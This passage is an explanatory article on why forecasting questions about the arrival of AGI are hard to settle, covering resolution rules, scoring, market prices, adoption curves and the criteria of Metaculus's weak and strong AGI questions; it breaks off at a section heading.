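# Why forecasting questions about the arrival of AGI are hard to settle when AI spreads gradually

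## How a forecasting question is settled, and why a gradual change has no single date

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Governments, companies and researchers want to know when it will arrive, and for some years people have put a probability or a date on its arrival on public platforms, in betting markets and in surveys of experts. Forecasters have had some success with elections and central-bank decisions, but AGI has proved much harder, in large part because the questions are hard to settle. Nobody can score a forecast until someone declares the question settled, and AI has improved unevenly and spread into use over years, with no obvious moment to do that.

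Most AGI forecasts answer an event-style question, meaning one about whether or when a defined event will happen. The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts such questions and scores the probabilities its users submit. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi also host them, and let users trade a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Questions on both kinds of site have a similar structure.

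### The parts of a question

"Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", a sample question in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, is about as clear-cut as forecasting questions get. That sentence is the title, and below it the writer sets out the resolution criteria, the written rules on what counts as the event and what evidence settles it. For the Moon question, these might require a living person to step onto the surface, and they might accept a space agency's statement as proof. The question opens on one day and closes on another, after which nobody can change a forecast. It also has a resolution date, by which the writer expects an answer, but this is often a guess. Resolution is the ruling that settles the question. On Metaculus only the site's administrators can give it, except that for a few exceptionally important questions the criteria name a person or panel, called a Resolution Council,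 to decide. On Kalshi the staff decide, and on Polymarket holders of a cryptocurrency vote.

The written criteria decide how a forecasting question is settled, even when its title suggests a different outcome. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators do not use the background text beside them to resolve questions. On Polymarket too, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), the named sources, end dates, edge cases and later clarifications take precedence over the title. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and traders who had bet that the United States would invade expected to collect. According to *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the market resolved No because its criteria defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over Venezuelan territory.

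Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* asks writers to leave little room for discretion, name a source that publishes regularly, state how borderline cases would count, and provide a fallback in case the source disappears. Metaculus rejects a question that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to settle, unless it is important enough. The guidelines also recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria had been met. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because nobody has specified how to tell one kind of AI goal from another, and "Has AGI arrived?" has the same problem.

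The usual way to make a vague forecasting question answerable is to operationalize it, which means replacing the vague idea with something observable. For the decline of the United States as a world power, Metaculus suggests asking about the country's rank in the IMF's GDP tables, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Each of these questions has a definite answer, but a reader may reasonably doubt that together they capture decline.

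### Rulings without an answer

Some questions end with neither a Yes nor a No. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. Since April 2023 it has used a separate label, Annulled, for cases where the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or where events have overturned one of its assumptions. An AGI question could end as Ambiguous if experts disagreed for years on whether a particular system met the description, or as Annulled if its criteria depended on a contest that the organizers had abandoned. Metaculus also warns against questions that can realistically end only in Yes or annulment. A question on whether some laboratory already has AGI in secret would be one of these.

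Forecasting questions are annulled fairly often even on ordinary subjects. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. For that study, AI systems wrote 1,499 new questions, all due within about three months, and an expert settled 100 of them by hand. Three had to be annulled because the data source was missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the figures. Questions with a horizon of ten or twenty years are more exposed to such failures. As *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out, a longer span gives the world more time to change in a way that leaves a question without a clear answer.

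Voiding a question removes the scores that reward forecasters for honest predictions. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, while a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect an average of +28 by entering 80% and only +21 by entering 90%, so the rule rewards honest forecasts. Metaculus then averages the score over the scheduled life of the question. If the event comes early, the remaining days count as zeros, which discourages people from entering extreme numbers at the start and retreating later.

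If a question is ruled Ambiguous or Annulled, none of the forecasts on it are scored. The possibility of such a ruling can also push forecasts and market prices away from the probability people give to Yes. Suppose a forecaster gives a question a 30% chance of Yes, 50% of No and 20% of Ambiguous. Only Yes and No earn a score, so the best number to enter is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Polymarket's contracts allow for an "unknown" outcome that pays 50 cents per share to each side. In such a market, the same beliefs make a Yes share worth 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40 cents, before any allowance for interest or risk.

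### Medians and prices

The headline number on Metaculus is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. For a question about a date, this community median is the date with half of the forecast probability before it. One person with an extreme view barely moves it, and forecasters' wealth doesn't affect how much their forecasts count.

A market price comes from trades, so people who stake more count for more. Unlike a median forecast, it also reflects how long buyers' money is tied up, since they can't get it back until the contract settles or they sell it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) therefore treats a price as the expected payoff multiplied by a discount factor, which is smaller the further away settlement is. Its example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No side traded at around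 $0.96. A buyer at that price would earn roughly 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year. That is a reasonable return on a near certainty, so the price is not evidence that traders saw a 4% chance of his return. The discount grows with the time to settlement. At an illustrative 4% a year, a dollar that is certain to arrive in ten years is worth about 67 cents today. Some platforms now pay interest on long-dated positions, which shrinks the discount.

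Prices in political markets also tend to sit too close to 50%, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns journalists not to automatically report a price of 70 cents a week before the outcome as a 70% chance. For AGI, the discount is probably the bigger problem, since the contracts that matter most would run the longest.

### Three dates in the word "arrival"

Timing is hard to forecast even when an event happens at a definite time. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied sets of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines, including a set on whether the United States would strike Iran. On February 21, 2026, the contract for a strike by February 28 traded at 0.20, the one for March 31 at 0.63 and the one for December 31 at 0.75. Traders thus thought a strike was likely within the year, but their prices implied only about a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.75) that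 a strike, if it came in 2026, would come by February 28. It came on February 28. Across 282 such sets, only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would.

AGI adds a difficulty that the Iran traders did not have, because people mean different events by its arrival. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organization RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, separate three stages:

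- *Capability existence*: the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment*: the point at which people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
- *Onset of societal transformation*: the point at which AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

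Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change. A researcher who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right, and they seem to disagree only because both use the word "arrival".

The stages also differ in how visible they are to the public. Outsiders may not learn that a capability exists until its owner tells them, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can show whether an AI has the broad, real-world abilities people care about most. Deployment and social change leave public evidence, but it builds up over time and no particular day stands out.

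Researchers disagree about how long the gaps between the stages will be. Those who expect long gaps point out that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. Regulatory approval, questions of liability and the reorganization of firms all take time, however good the technology is. Those who expect short gaps answer that software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and that a sufficiently capable system could help solve the problems of its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues don't settle the question and think it may stay open until people can watch much more capable systems face these obstacles, but question writers have to choose a stage before then.

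### One curve, many dates

Choosing the stage still leaves a date to fix, because deployment takes the form of diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology into use. Diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users come in. A standard formula for it is

share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

where share(t) is the fraction of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, m is the midpoint at which half have done so, and r sets the speed. The ratio of users to non-users multiplies by exp(r) every year. At 10% adoption that ratio is 1 to 9, and at 90% it is 9 to 1, which is 81 times larger. The passage from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/r years.

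For illustration, let r = 0.5 and m = 2031. Adoption then reaches 10% in about 2026.6, 50% in 2031 and 90% in about 2035.4, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 8.8 years. Suppose three question writers each define arrival by a threshold, the level of a measured quantity at which the event counts as having happened, and pick 10%, 50% and 90%. Three forecasters, each answering a different one of these questions, will give dates spread over almost nine years even if they agree on every detail of the curve. At half the speed, with r = 0.25, the 10% and 90% dates are 17.6 years apart.

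Measurement error makes the dates even less certain, especially near the ends of the curve. If the survey that settles the question can be wrong by five percentage points either way, it might show 50% at any time between about 2030.6 and 2031.4, a window of about ten months. The curve is flatter near 90%, so the survey might show that level at any time between about 2034.5 and 2036.9. A question writer who picks a high threshold to be sure the change is real therefore gets a less precise date. And if some users never adopt the technology, so that the curve levels off at 85%, the 90% question will never resolve Yes, however thoroughly the technology has changed the 85% who did adopt it.

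Using the formula also requires agreement on what to count. The share of firms that have bought a license, the share of workers who use the tool every day and the share of working hours it takes over follow separate curves with different midpoints.

### Uneven capability and lists of conditions

A question that asks only whether the capability exists, and leaves its spread aside, is also hard to settle, because an AI system can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others at the same time. The field often calls this uneven capability "jaggedness". In a 2023 field experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used the model GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, than those without it when the work was within the model's range, but they did substantially worse on tasks outside that range.

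AI models can make mistakes where a person would not expect them. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives an arithmetic problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with the added remark that five of them were a bit smaller than average. The remark is irrelevant, and the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that such remarks made every model they tested perform substantially worse. Models have improved a great deal since, so examples like this go out of date quickly, but their abilities may remain uneven. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argued that we should expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven.

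An AI system that is better at some tasks than others has no single level to compare with the human one, so whether it matches humans depends on which tasks the examiner includes and how the examiner combines them. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues score ten mental abilities separately against a well-educated adult, which gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. They add that their measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) includes the objection that whoever claims to have AGI usually picks the tasks, and that people can add or remove tasks afterwards. The human level also changes, since people with better tools and more education can do more, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, and AI is one of those tools.

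Forecasting questions about AGI often list several different tests and require a system to pass all of them, as both of Metaculus's well-known AGI questions do. This prevents a question from being settled by a system that excels at only one thing. It also tends to make the forecast date later, by an amount that is easy to underestimate.

Suppose a forecasting question requires four conditions, each 80% likely to be met by a given date. If they are independent, so that news about one gives no information about the others, the chance that all four are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A forecaster can therefore be confident that each condition will be met and still think that at least one probably won't be.

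Independence is a poor assumption for AI, though, since the same advances in computing power and training tend to help with all four conditions. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the field moves fast, in which case each condition is 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it moves slowly, in which case each is 35% likely. Each condition is still 80% likely overall, but the chance of meeting all four rises to 0.61. If the four were always met or missed together, it would be 0.80. Dependence can also lower the chance. If work on one condition drew people and money away from the rest, so that no two conditions could fail together, the chance would drop to 0.20. Four estimates of 80% are therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 80% for the whole question, and a forecaster who gives only those estimates has left out how the conditions depend on one another.

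Dates shift in the same way, because the question resolves only when the last condition is met. Suppose each condition's chance of having been met by a given year follows the S-curve above, reaching 50% in 2031. If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them have been met by 2031 is one in sixteen. That chance reaches 50% only when each condition stands at about 84%, which happens in 2034.3. If the fourth condition is a test of physical skill that lags years behind the written ones, the median date for the whole question will follow that condition, and news of progress on the other three will hardly change it.

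### What a forecast of 22% is a forecast of

Suppose a writer has found criteria that everyone accepts. For the question to resolve Yes, the world still has to deliver more than the capability. Somebody must run the test that the criteria describe, which may need money, judges and access to the system, and whoever rules on the question must accept the result. The chance of a Yes is therefore a product:

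P(capability exists) × P(someone runs the test, if it exists) × P(the judge accepts the result, if someone runs the test)

Illustrative values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.216, or about 22%. The table breaks these numbers down by what has happened when the deadline passes.

| State of the world at the deadline | Probability |
|---|---|
| The capability does not exist | 10% |
| It exists, but nobody has run the test | 63% |
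| It exists and someone has run the test, but the judge rejects the result | 5.4% |
| It exists and the question resolves Yes | 21.6% |

Forecasters who give the question a 22% chance of resolving Yes think the capability itself is 90% likely, so a reader who sees a title about AGI and takes 22% as the chance of AGI is wrong by a factor of about four. A No is also easy to misread, because the capability exists in 68.4 points of the 78.4% of cases where the question does not resolve Yes. Changes in the forecast can mislead too. If a foundation offers to pay for the test and the middle factor rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the forecast doubles to 43% even though AI has not changed. If a laboratory removes all remaining doubt about the capability, the forecast rises only from 22% to 24%.

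Evidence from markets on other subjects suggests that traders forecast the ruling as well as the event. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes prices on platforms that settle disputes by vote as a mixture of beliefs about the event and expectations of how voters will rule, which a casual reader of the price cannot separate. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market on forces entering Iran that resolved Yes when most of its traders expected No. Those who bought No were reacting to public information about an ambiguous criterion, so it would be misleading to attribute their losses to a lack of skill. As far as that paper records, nobody yet has a method for separating uncertainty about the event from uncertainty about the ruling in a price.

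The product above leaves out one way the question could resolve Yes. A system that falls well short of AGI might pass the test as written, and a judge following the criteria would have to accept it. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of existing by the deadline, and the question would resolve Yes in 81% of the cases with AGI and 27% of the cases without it. The forecast should then be 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.27, or 49%, which overstates the chance of AGI by nine points. Sarma and colleagues think that platforms' criteria do tend to be easier to meet than AGI itself. A platform has to narrow the target to make it verifiable, and a narrower target is easier to hit, so its dates are probably earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions. Whether a forecast is too high or too low as an estimate of AGI therefore depends on its criteria. A cheap test that a specialized system could pass raises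 the forecast, while an expensive test that nobody has promised to run lowers it.

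## Metaculus's question on the first "weakly general" AI

On January 18, 2020, a Metaculus user who posts as Anthony opened a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system would arrive. About 1,800 people have since forecast the date. "Weakly general" here means that one system can pass four tests that have little to do with one another, all of which Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

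- reliably pass a Turing test of the type used to award the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronoun understanding;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
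- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

"Easy" doesn't quite fit the SAT requirement, since three quarters of students by definition score below the 75th percentile. Anthony also required the system to be "unified", meaning it should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the game. He wanted to exclude a bundle of specialized programs sold under one name.

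The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, which could be long before the vote.

### The Turing test and the end of the Loebner Prize

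In a Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a regular contest of this kind. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that the contest's first organizers saw no chance that a program could pass the test as Alan Turing had described it, so they changed the format and the scoring. They recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and made sure that none had special expertise in computer science. From 1995 the judges could talk about anything. The best program each year won a bronze medal, and a silver medal was reserved for any program that could fool half the judges.

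*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the finals worked up to 2018. Four judges, four programs and four people took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person, so every program faced 100 minutes of questioning. The post rates this as the hardest of Anthony's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, and a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. A program can also reveal that it is not human by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, remarked that a program able to give the exact population of Norway would not seem very human.

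With only four judges, luck matters a lot. If a program imitated a person perfectly, each judge would have a 50% chance of guessing wrong, so the program would fool at least two of the four, and win the silver medal, about 69% of the time. A much worse program that had a 20% chance of fooling each judge would still win about 18% of the time. Anthony asked for a system that passes "reliably", but did not say how many contests it should enter or win.

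The contest with judges had already ended when he wrote this. In 2019 the organizers ran the prize in a very different format, without judges, and then discontinued it. Anthony's wording still works because he asked for a test *of the type* that would win the medal, and anyone could hold one. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the prize itself. It opened on September 24, 2021, and five people forecast it, with a median of July 2031. The administrators resolved it as Ambiguous, which Metaculus dates to October 27, 2021.

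Some people think an AI has since met the Turing test condition. In a February 2026 post, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News's *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But the best-known Turing test of GPT-4.5 used five-minute conversations, a fifth as long as a Loebner round. It is good evidence that the model can pass for human with ordinary people in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for 100 minutes with judges who are looking for its weaknesses.

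### Pronouns and exam papers

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by understanding the situation. In "The ladder would not fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder. If "short" replaces "long", "it" means the van. WinoGrande, which Anthony gave as an example of a robust version, is a much larger collection. Its makers removed many items that a program could solve by word association.

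Mollick probably credited GPT-3 too early. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in OpenAI's 2023 technical report, just short of the 90% that Anthony required. Models have improved so much since then that they presumably exceed 90%, and hardly anyone debating the question treats the pronoun test as the obstacle.

The SAT condition is hard to check because it limits the training data to ten exams, though the exam itself looks easier to pass. In the same report, GPT-4 scored 700 in SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, and newer models can read a photographed exam page without trouble. But companies train their models on enormous amounts of text and rarely publish what is in it, so outsiders cannot check whether a model stayed under the limit. One trader on the prediction site Manifold bet that every current model had seen SAT questions, and added that nobody would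 bother to exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". The condition may have become harder to meet as models improved, because better models have generally trained on more text.

Anthony presumably added the limit so that a system could not pass by memorizing old exams, which was a sensible precaution in 2020. Because of the limit, a model today could answer every question correctly on a new exam and still fail the condition as written.

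### Twenty-four rooms

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, collects keys to open doors, and dies often. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. DQN, which DeepMind used to master many Atari games in 2015, scored zero on this one. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) explains that the first level has 24 rooms, some of them dark unless the player has found a torch. A player can finish the level after visiting 15, so Anthony's condition requires up to nine more that someone who only wanted to win would skip.

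The game runs at 60 frames per second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Programs built specially for such games have reached all the rooms, but not within that limit and not in the way the criteria describe. Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, ran Go-Explore, a well-known method that archives the positions it reaches and returns to promising ones to explore further. It reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs, after a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours. It restored saved copies of the game, which nobody can do with standard controls, and used some built-in knowledge of this game.

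Lintunen and Machado's own agent, Wayfarer, plays the game continuously, without such restores. They trained it for 200 million frames, about 926 hours. It beat the other agents they compared it with on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but a human reference player did at least as well. Neither program can hold a conversation, so neither could meet the rest of the criteria.

High scores in the game can also mislead. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) documents a bug in the middle room of each level, where a player carrying a key can jump off a rope, lose the key and collect a reward. A key in the first room reappears after a while, so an agent can repeat this forever without entering new rooms. Anthony avoided this problem by counting rooms instead of points.

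General-purpose models were poor at such games until recently. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o recognized that it should fetch the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* but could not carry out the moves, and it scored 0, compared with 4,753 for a human. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had leading models play ten games from the 1990s in real time, and the best completed 0.48% of the material. The models responded too slowly, but pausing the games while they thought raised the figure only to 1.6%.

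By the autumn of 2026 the picture had changed:

- Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model finished the three-dimensional puzzle game for $571 in computing charges.
- To play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out for themselves, the same model kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a notation of its own, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes.
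- *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a dungeon of rooms, keys, hazards and treasures, which players get five attempts to learn. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's Claude Code software, matched the best human score in every trial and needed 2.3 attempts on average to reach it, while the best human needed all five. In another agent program, OpenCode, the same model fell just short, at an average of 98.8% of that score.

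None of these results involves getting through the 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires precisely timed jumps, whereas the ARC games wait for the player to move. But the results make it much harder to believe that a current model would need more than 100 hours to do it.

A run would raise new questions about what the criteria mean. Anthony's phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play suggests that only game time counts, so a model could pause to think, but he didn't say so. Large models have also probably read walkthroughs of the game, which was released in 1984, and it isn't clear that a model that has read them has "learned" the game from visual inputs alone.

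### One system and its judges

Even if every entry in Mollick's tally is right, it credits three different models with three different tests, and Anthony asked for one system. The criteria require someone to demonstrate that a later model can do what earlier ones did, or a developer to vouch for it, even if it is reasonable to assume that it can. A developer who vouches for the model must also vouch for the limit on SAT exams.

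The unified clause has also become harder to apply. Current models write and run code, so an agent might play *Montezuma's Revenge* by writing a search program like Go-Explore and running it on the game. That could count as a single system using a tool, or as the kind of assembly that Anthony meant to exclude. Anthony and his two experts would have to decide, and forecasters today have to guess what they would choose.

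Online arguments about the question have mostly been between people who go by its spirit and people who go by its text. When Microsoft researchers wrote of "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, one forum user asked why anyone was still forecasting *weak* AGI, and another answered that the forecast was about these specific tests. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer, judged the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and said the Atari condition was keeping it open. Mollick returned to the subject in March 2026, and Blockchain.News, in *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), again listed the Atari game as the only criterion not yet met.

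In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a LessWrong discussion from the GPT-4 period, commenters thought the silver medal was the real barrier, partly because a judge could ask the model to play a board game by text and watch it fail. One was amused that a text-based system might fail to qualify on the technicality of not playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. The two groups agreed that one condition was keeping the question from resolving but disagreed about which.

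### The median moves away

In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by July 2024. The LessWrong post on the Loebner Prize described that as hard to imagine, and the question did not resolve by then. The table shows later forecasts for the question, which Metaculus now titles *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The last column gives the dates between which forecasters placed the middle half of the probability.

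| Date of reading | Community median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 |
| June 30, 2025 | February 7, 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| September 5, 2025 | April 16, 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | – |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
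| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved more than sixteen months later. Over roughly the same period, AI progressed faster than most people had expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

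Much of the shift comes from the passage of time, without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. On June 30, 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on the event happening before November 20, 2025. If that day passed without a resolution and a forecaster learned nothing else, the new median would split the remaining 75% in half, so it would fall where the June forecast reached 62.5% (25% + 37.5%). The June forecast reached 50% in February 2027 and 75% in December 2029. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the new median is in July 2028. More realistically, the probability thins out over time, which puts the new median in early 2028.

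The same calculation for mid-June 2026 gives a date between late 2028 and early 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was June 23, 2028, so forecasters expected weakly general AI slightly sooner than their earlier forecast implied, although the date was much later than the median a year earlier. The calculation is rough, partly because Anthony's rules allow a ruling to set a date earlier than the ruling itself, so a date that has passed is still possible.

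What remains to explain is why forecasters in 2025 expected a resolution that did not come.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that nobody has had a reason to run the tests. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, an Atari game from 1984 has no commercial value, and no company benefits from counting the SAT exams in its data. One LessWrong commenter argued that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the uncertainty would be about when someone would find it worthwhile. This is the factor P(someone runs the test, if it exists) in the calculation set out earlier, and it would account for a median that stayed roughly 19 to 25 months away in every reading from June 2025 to June 2026. The weakness of this explanation is that the rules don't strictly require a test. A developer could resolve the question with a confident statement, which would take almost no effort if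 the model were good enough. But a careful developer could hardly make that statement about a model trained on more than nine SAT exams.

Forecasters may also have come to read the text more strictly. The 25% chance of a resolution by July 2024 is hard to reconcile with a careful reading of the Loebner rules, while later forecasters do seem to have taken the criteria literally. Mollick's tally in February 2026 suggested that only one item was left, yet the median forecast in March was about six months later than it had been the previous October. This shows that forecasters didn't share his looser reading, but not that they had ever held it.

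Inattention can explain some of the numbers, but not a move to later dates. People who entered a forecast years ago and forgot it would mostly have left early dates, which would keep the median earlier, though the extra weight on recent forecasts limits the effect. Not everyone took the question very seriously, either. In October 2025, the page listed "key factors" that users could vote on. The possibility that an AI might become a student at an arts university in Vienna got 22 votes, while the publication of evaluations for long chains of agent actions got one.

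The forecasts on a smaller Metaculus question also look careless. In May 2025, 61 forecasters on *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of January 2026 for AI learning the game in under 30 minutes. Learning to play may be easier than exploring every room, but at that time the best general-purpose models could barely get beyond the start of any game, and the specialized programs needed hundreds of hours.

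Doubt about capability was justified in 2025, and the game results from that year are the best evidence for it, but it explains the forecast much less well by late 2026. The median moved almost ten months earlier between the June 2026 reading and the next one, which may have been a response to better models. Forecasters also clearly knew that models were improving, since the same Metaculus listing shows a forecast of 96.5% for the best score by the end of 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Yet half of the probability still lay after September 2027. Most of the forecasters probably don't believe that AI will remain unable to do these four things until then.

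### Leaving it to the experts

Manifold, where people trade in play money and a market's creator usually settles it, hosted a version without Metaculus's strict tests. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* linked to the Metaculus question, whose median forecast was October 18, 2025 when the market opened. But the market's creator, who posts as VictorLi, wrote that it would resolve Yes if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had been achieved.

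Traders immediately asked what this meant. One asked whether the market could resolve Yes if nobody had attempted the Loebner test but experts thought a system would pass. VictorLi replied that he would resolve it Yes if he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He admitted that the majority was a vague measure and said he would use common sense. Another trader asked what would happen if a system definitely failed at *Montezuma's Revenge* but experts called it weak AGI anyway. A third objected that people in the industry would exaggerate what their products could do, and compared relying on them to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

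The expert rule avoided the need for tests that nobody runs, but no list of experts existed and no one had arranged to poll them. The ruling on January 1, 2026 therefore rested on one person's impression of what other people thought. In March 2025 the market stood at 29%. Metaculus forecasters, working from the strict criteria, had put the chance of a resolution by the end of 2025 at between 25% and 50%.

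VictorLi was also trading in the market he was going to settle. He said he basically expected a system he would call weak AGI to exist by the deadline, but he had bet on No because he doubted that the experts would recognize it.

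## Metaculus's question on the first "general" AI

Seven months after Anthony's question opened, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett added a harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which dropped the word "weakly". People now usually quote its median forecast as Metaculus's date for AGI. About 1,900 people have contributed forecasts. Anthony described his tests as easy for a typical graduate, while Barnett's only had to be possible for "at least some humans".

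The play-money site Manifold hosts a copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which preserves an older wording in full. Under that wording, a single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent kit, from instructions written for people;
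- score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and at least 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The conversation and the model car each require only one successful demonstration. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. As in Anthony's question, the system must be unified. For example, it must be able to report its progress while it builds the car.

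The question resolves through a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers, as in Anthony's question, or through a majority vote by a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses, whichever comes first. Anthony reserved his committee for disputed claims, but Barnett's wording seems to let the committee declare that a system qualifies even if nobody has run the tests. In practice, a careful committee would probably hesitate to approve a robot that nobody had seen build anything.

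### Criteria that changed along the way

Barnett's question opened on August 23, 2020, but its criteria include MMLU, which came out that September, and APPS, which came out in 2021. They also include a "circa-2021" Ferrari kit. Someone must therefore have rewritten the criteria after forecasting began, so the earliest forecasters answered a different question.

The criteria had changed again by February 26, 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The MMLU condition now required only a 90% average, with no minimum for each subject. Manifold's copy is meant to resolve by the same criteria as the original, but it still lists the 75% minimum.

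Dropping it made sense because a system that knew virology perfectly might still have scored below 75%. In a 2024 audit of MMLU, Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

### The written tests fall first

MMLU is the clearest case of saturation among the four conditions. In September 2020, a user opened a separate question about it, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (isinlor, 2020), with a closing date at the end of 2040. It resolved as June 20, 2025.

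APPS has no official date of this kind. In the paper that introduced it, the best model solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems. Hardly anyone now doubts that leading models can solve interview questions, but companies have moved on to harder programming tests and rarely publish APPS scores. Anyone who wanted to prove that the condition had been met would probably have to run the test themselves, and any faulty problems in it would make a 90% score harder to reach.

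The long conversation is less likely to saturate, because the judges can change their questions as models improve. People have made separate bets on whether any system could pass it.

### A robot and a box of parts

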